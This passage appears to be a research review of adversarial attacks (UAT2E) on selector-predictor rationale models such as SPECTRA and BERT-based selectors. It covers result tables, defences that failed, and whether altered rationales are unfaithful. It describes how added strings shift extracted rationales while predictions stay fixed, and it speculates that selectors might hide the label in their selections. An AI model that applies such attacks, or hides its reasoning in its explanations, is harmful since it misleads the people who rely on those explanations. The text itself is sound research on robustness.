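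The experiments covered five models: Lei and colleagues' model; Paranjape and colleagues' information-bottleneck model; SPECTRA, which computes its mask by constrained optimisation instead of sampling; FR, whose selector and predictor share an encoder; and DR, which adjusts the selector's learning rate during training. The datasets were movie reviews, FEVER, MultiRC, beer reviews (appearance) and hotel reviews (location). Combining these models and datasets with two types of network, training with and without human rationales, and both versions of the attack gave 200 tests.

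All five models proved fragile. Zhang and colleagues considered predictions broadly consistent if accuracy changed by no more than 5%, and they measured rationale changes only on texts whose prediction stayed the same. They advise against ranking the models by these results, because some differences come from how a model selects words. For instance, Paranjape and colleagues' model always picks a fixed number of words when it makes predictions, so the length of its rationales can't change much.

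The most detailed figures are for SPECTRA on beer reviews. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with hand-written text from an earlier study, which aims to change the prediction:

| Measure | UAT2E | Hand-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 91.7% → 91.1% | 91.1% → 76.9% |
| Agreement with annotators, before and after | 38.6% → 26.9% | 38.3% → 37.0% |
| Share of added words that the selector picks | 51% | 15% |
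| Share of the original rationale that it still picks | 58% | 83% |
| The same share, counting only words that annotators marked | 83% | 91% |

UAT2E text barely affects accuracy but lowers agreement with annotators by 11.6 points, whereas the hand-written text lowers accuracy by 14 points and hardly affects agreement. (The paper reports a 3.95-point fall in agreement for the hand-written text, but its scores give 1.26.) Detecting both problems therefore requires measuring both accuracy and agreement.

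Agreement can fall even when the rationales lose no relevant words. The paper calls its measure of agreement an F1 score, but the formula is intersection over union. An average beer review in the dataset has 143 words, of which annotators marked about 26. Suppose the original rationale also has 26 words and shares 14 with the annotation, which gives an agreement of 14/38, or 37%. The attack adds 25 words to the review. If the selector keeps its whole original rationale and also picks 13 of the added words, agreement falls to 14/51, or 27%, which alone would account for most of the reported drop.

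In the last two rows, the selector did drop some words, but mainly ones that annotators had not marked. In the same example, 42% of the original rationale is about 11 words, while 17% of the marked words is only two or three. For SPECTRA on these reviews, the attack therefore added irrelevant words to the rationale more than it removed evidence.

In other cases the change looks worse. Zhang and colleagues report that on beer reviews, Lei and colleagues' model degenerated in 57.0% of the texts affected by the attack, tending more to select punctuation and other meaningless words. On the same dataset, DR selected text about aspects other than appearance in 48.1% of affected texts. These percentages leave out the unaffected texts, so they do not measure how often the attack succeeds.

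Calling the additions "small" also understates their size, since 25 words lengthen an average beer review by 17%. The comparison with hand-written text isn't quite fair, because the earlier study's template produces one short sentence. Movie reviews average 777 words, but the models take at most 256 tokens, so the added strings may have pushed some of the original text out of the input. A comparison with 25 randomly chosen words would help show how much the instability depends on the search.

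### Defences that did not help much

Replacing a small recurrent network with BERT did not prevent the problem. BERT's rationales generally lost more agreement in absolute terms and grew more in length, but their relative loss of agreement was smaller because they started with more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT makes explanations more susceptible to attack, but this holds on only some of their measures.

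Training the selector on human rationales did not help either. These selectors still chose meaningless and added words, and they dropped some of the words that annotators had marked.

The third defence, from Li, Hu and colleagues' *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2021), was to train on texts in which names, places and numbers outside the annotated rationale had been replaced. Their method, which also made small changes to the word vectors during training, cut the success rate of strong attacks on the prediction from 96% to 27%. When Zhang and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on such texts, its rationales did not become much more stable. On movie reviews, the version with a recurrent network became less stable.

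The label loss hardly changes when the selector moves from one phrase to another and the predictor still outputs "positive", so it does little to keep the rationale fixed. Doing that would probably require a separate penalty for changes in the selection.

Withholding the model's weights would offer only partial protection. Strings found with one model also changed the rationales of others, though less strongly.

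### When selecting words protects the prediction

In the earlier study, *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Chen, He and colleagues hoped that selection would make predictions more reliable. If someone adds "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review, a full-text classifier has to process the sentence, but a selector can leave it out so that the predictor never receives it.

They compared two rationale models, Paranjape and colleagues' and SPECTRA, with a BERT classifier that read the full text. Adding random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points. The strongest test added a sentence that resembled the task but did not change the correct answer. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, for example, it was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The table shows accuracy before and after, except for SQuAD, a dataset of questions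 answered with a passage from a text, where it shows F1:

| Dataset | Full text | Paranjape and colleagues' model | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

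Chen and colleagues conclude that the rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five datasets, because their scores fall less under attack. But the rationale models often start from lower scores. On SQuAD, both still score lower than the full-text model after the attack, and on MultiRC all three end up within a point of each other. The clear gains are on beer reviews for both rationale models, and on FEVER for Paranjape and colleagues' model.

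The hotel results show how selection can make things worse. When the added sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", Paranjape and colleagues' model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", it did so 50% of the time. On beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. "Dirty" is normally good evidence about a hotel's cleanliness, but the selector passed it on without the context showing that it described a car.

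On the hotel reviews, this model's agreement with annotators fell only from 23.5 to 22.6, even though its accuracy fell by almost 35 points. It selected only 18.4% of the added text on average, but one adjective from a five-token sentence can be enough to reverse the prediction.

On FEVER, Chen and colleagues also sorted predictions by what the selector had picked when the misleading sentence came first. Paranjape and colleagues' model was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the annotated evidence and left out the misleading sentence, and 73.6% of the time when it did the reverse. This suggests that the selection affected the prediction, though the selector may also have done better on texts that were easier to classify.

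The most successful remedy was to insert two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalise the selector for choosing them. After this training, Paranjape and colleagues' model selected the misleading sentence in about 9% of FEVER examples, down from 56%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%. The Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the misleading ones, so the selector seems to have learned a fairly general ability to ignore irrelevant text. Training on human rationales, by contrast, made scores fall further, by 3 to 9 points, on all three datasets where the study tried it. The study did not test UAT2E, so it is unclear whether the Wikipedia sentences would also make rationales more stable against that attack.

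### Later tests and InfoCal

UAT2E may still be the most recent dedicated test of whether extracted rationales are stable. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no newer ones. The attacker in A2I, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, selects words from a text without altering it, so its success rate doesn't measure stability.

Neither study tested InfoCal, and Sha and colleagues do not report a test with altered texts in their main experiments. There are reasons to expect different results from InfoCal, though not all of them favour it. To make their comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues left out penalties that favour unbroken phrases, whereas InfoCal has a language-model term. This term might train the selector to avoid strings of unrelated words, or to select a whole added sentence if the sentence is fluent. InfoCal doesn't use the guider or the language model at prediction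 time, so neither can correct a selection that an attack has changed.

### An unfaithful rationale or a different computation

In a selector-predictor model, a rationale can change while the text and label stay nearly the same, and still accurately show what the predictor received. For example, if the predictor receives "a gorgeous deep amber colour" from one review and "into a pint glass" from a nearly identical one, its computation changes even if it outputs "positive" both times. The change would make the rationale unfaithful if similar decisions on similar inputs always reflected similar reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as one of the assumptions behind judgments of faithfulness, but it can be false in these models.

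The prediction can also change while the rationale stays the same. Li and colleagues give the example of a film review that a BERT classifier labels positive with 100% confidence. Changing some names and a year makes the label negative with 80% confidence but leaves the rationale the same. This is possible because the classifier reads the whole text. A predictor that sees only the rationale has to give the same label if the words and their positions are unchanged.

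A rationale can accurately show what the predictor read without explaining why the label stayed the same. UAT2E adds the same strings to positive and negative texts, so the strings can't indicate the label, yet SPECTRA classified about 91% of the beer reviews correctly. Either the predictor used words from the original review that remained in the rationale, or the selector encoded the label in its selection. The first explanation is more likely in most cases, since SPECTRA kept 83% of the marked words it had originally selected. It can't apply when a rationale contains only added words, but in those cases the predictor may have fallen back on a default label.

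SPECTRA's rationales also contained only about half of the added words, so some of the omitted words may have helped change the selection without reaching the predictor.

When a rationale explains a separate full-text classifier, a change in the rationale is more likely to be an error. Suppose the classifier gives the altered beer review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Removing "a gorgeous deep amber colour" lowers the probability to 0.55, while removing "into a pint glass" lowers it only to 0.94. The classifier still depends on the colour, so the new rationale is misleading. This comparison is imperfect because the classifier may react strangely to text with missing words.

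A reader who has only the label and the highlighted words can't distinguish these cases. A highlighted comma could result from an attack, a code or poor training, and the reader can't tell from a sensible phrase whether the selector would still have chosen it if the text were slightly different. The full text would help the reader spot a UAT2E attack, whose strings look like nonsense, but "My car is dirty" could be an ordinary digression in a hotel review.

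Someone who can rerun the system could test a rationale by deleting a suspicious sentence or adding a harmless one. If the highlights move but the label doesn't change, other words could also have led to that label. Unchanged highlights are mildly reassuring, but a selector that uses commas as a code could pass the same test. Readers of a printed rationale can't run the test, so the developer would have to run it and publish how much of a typical rationale stays the same.
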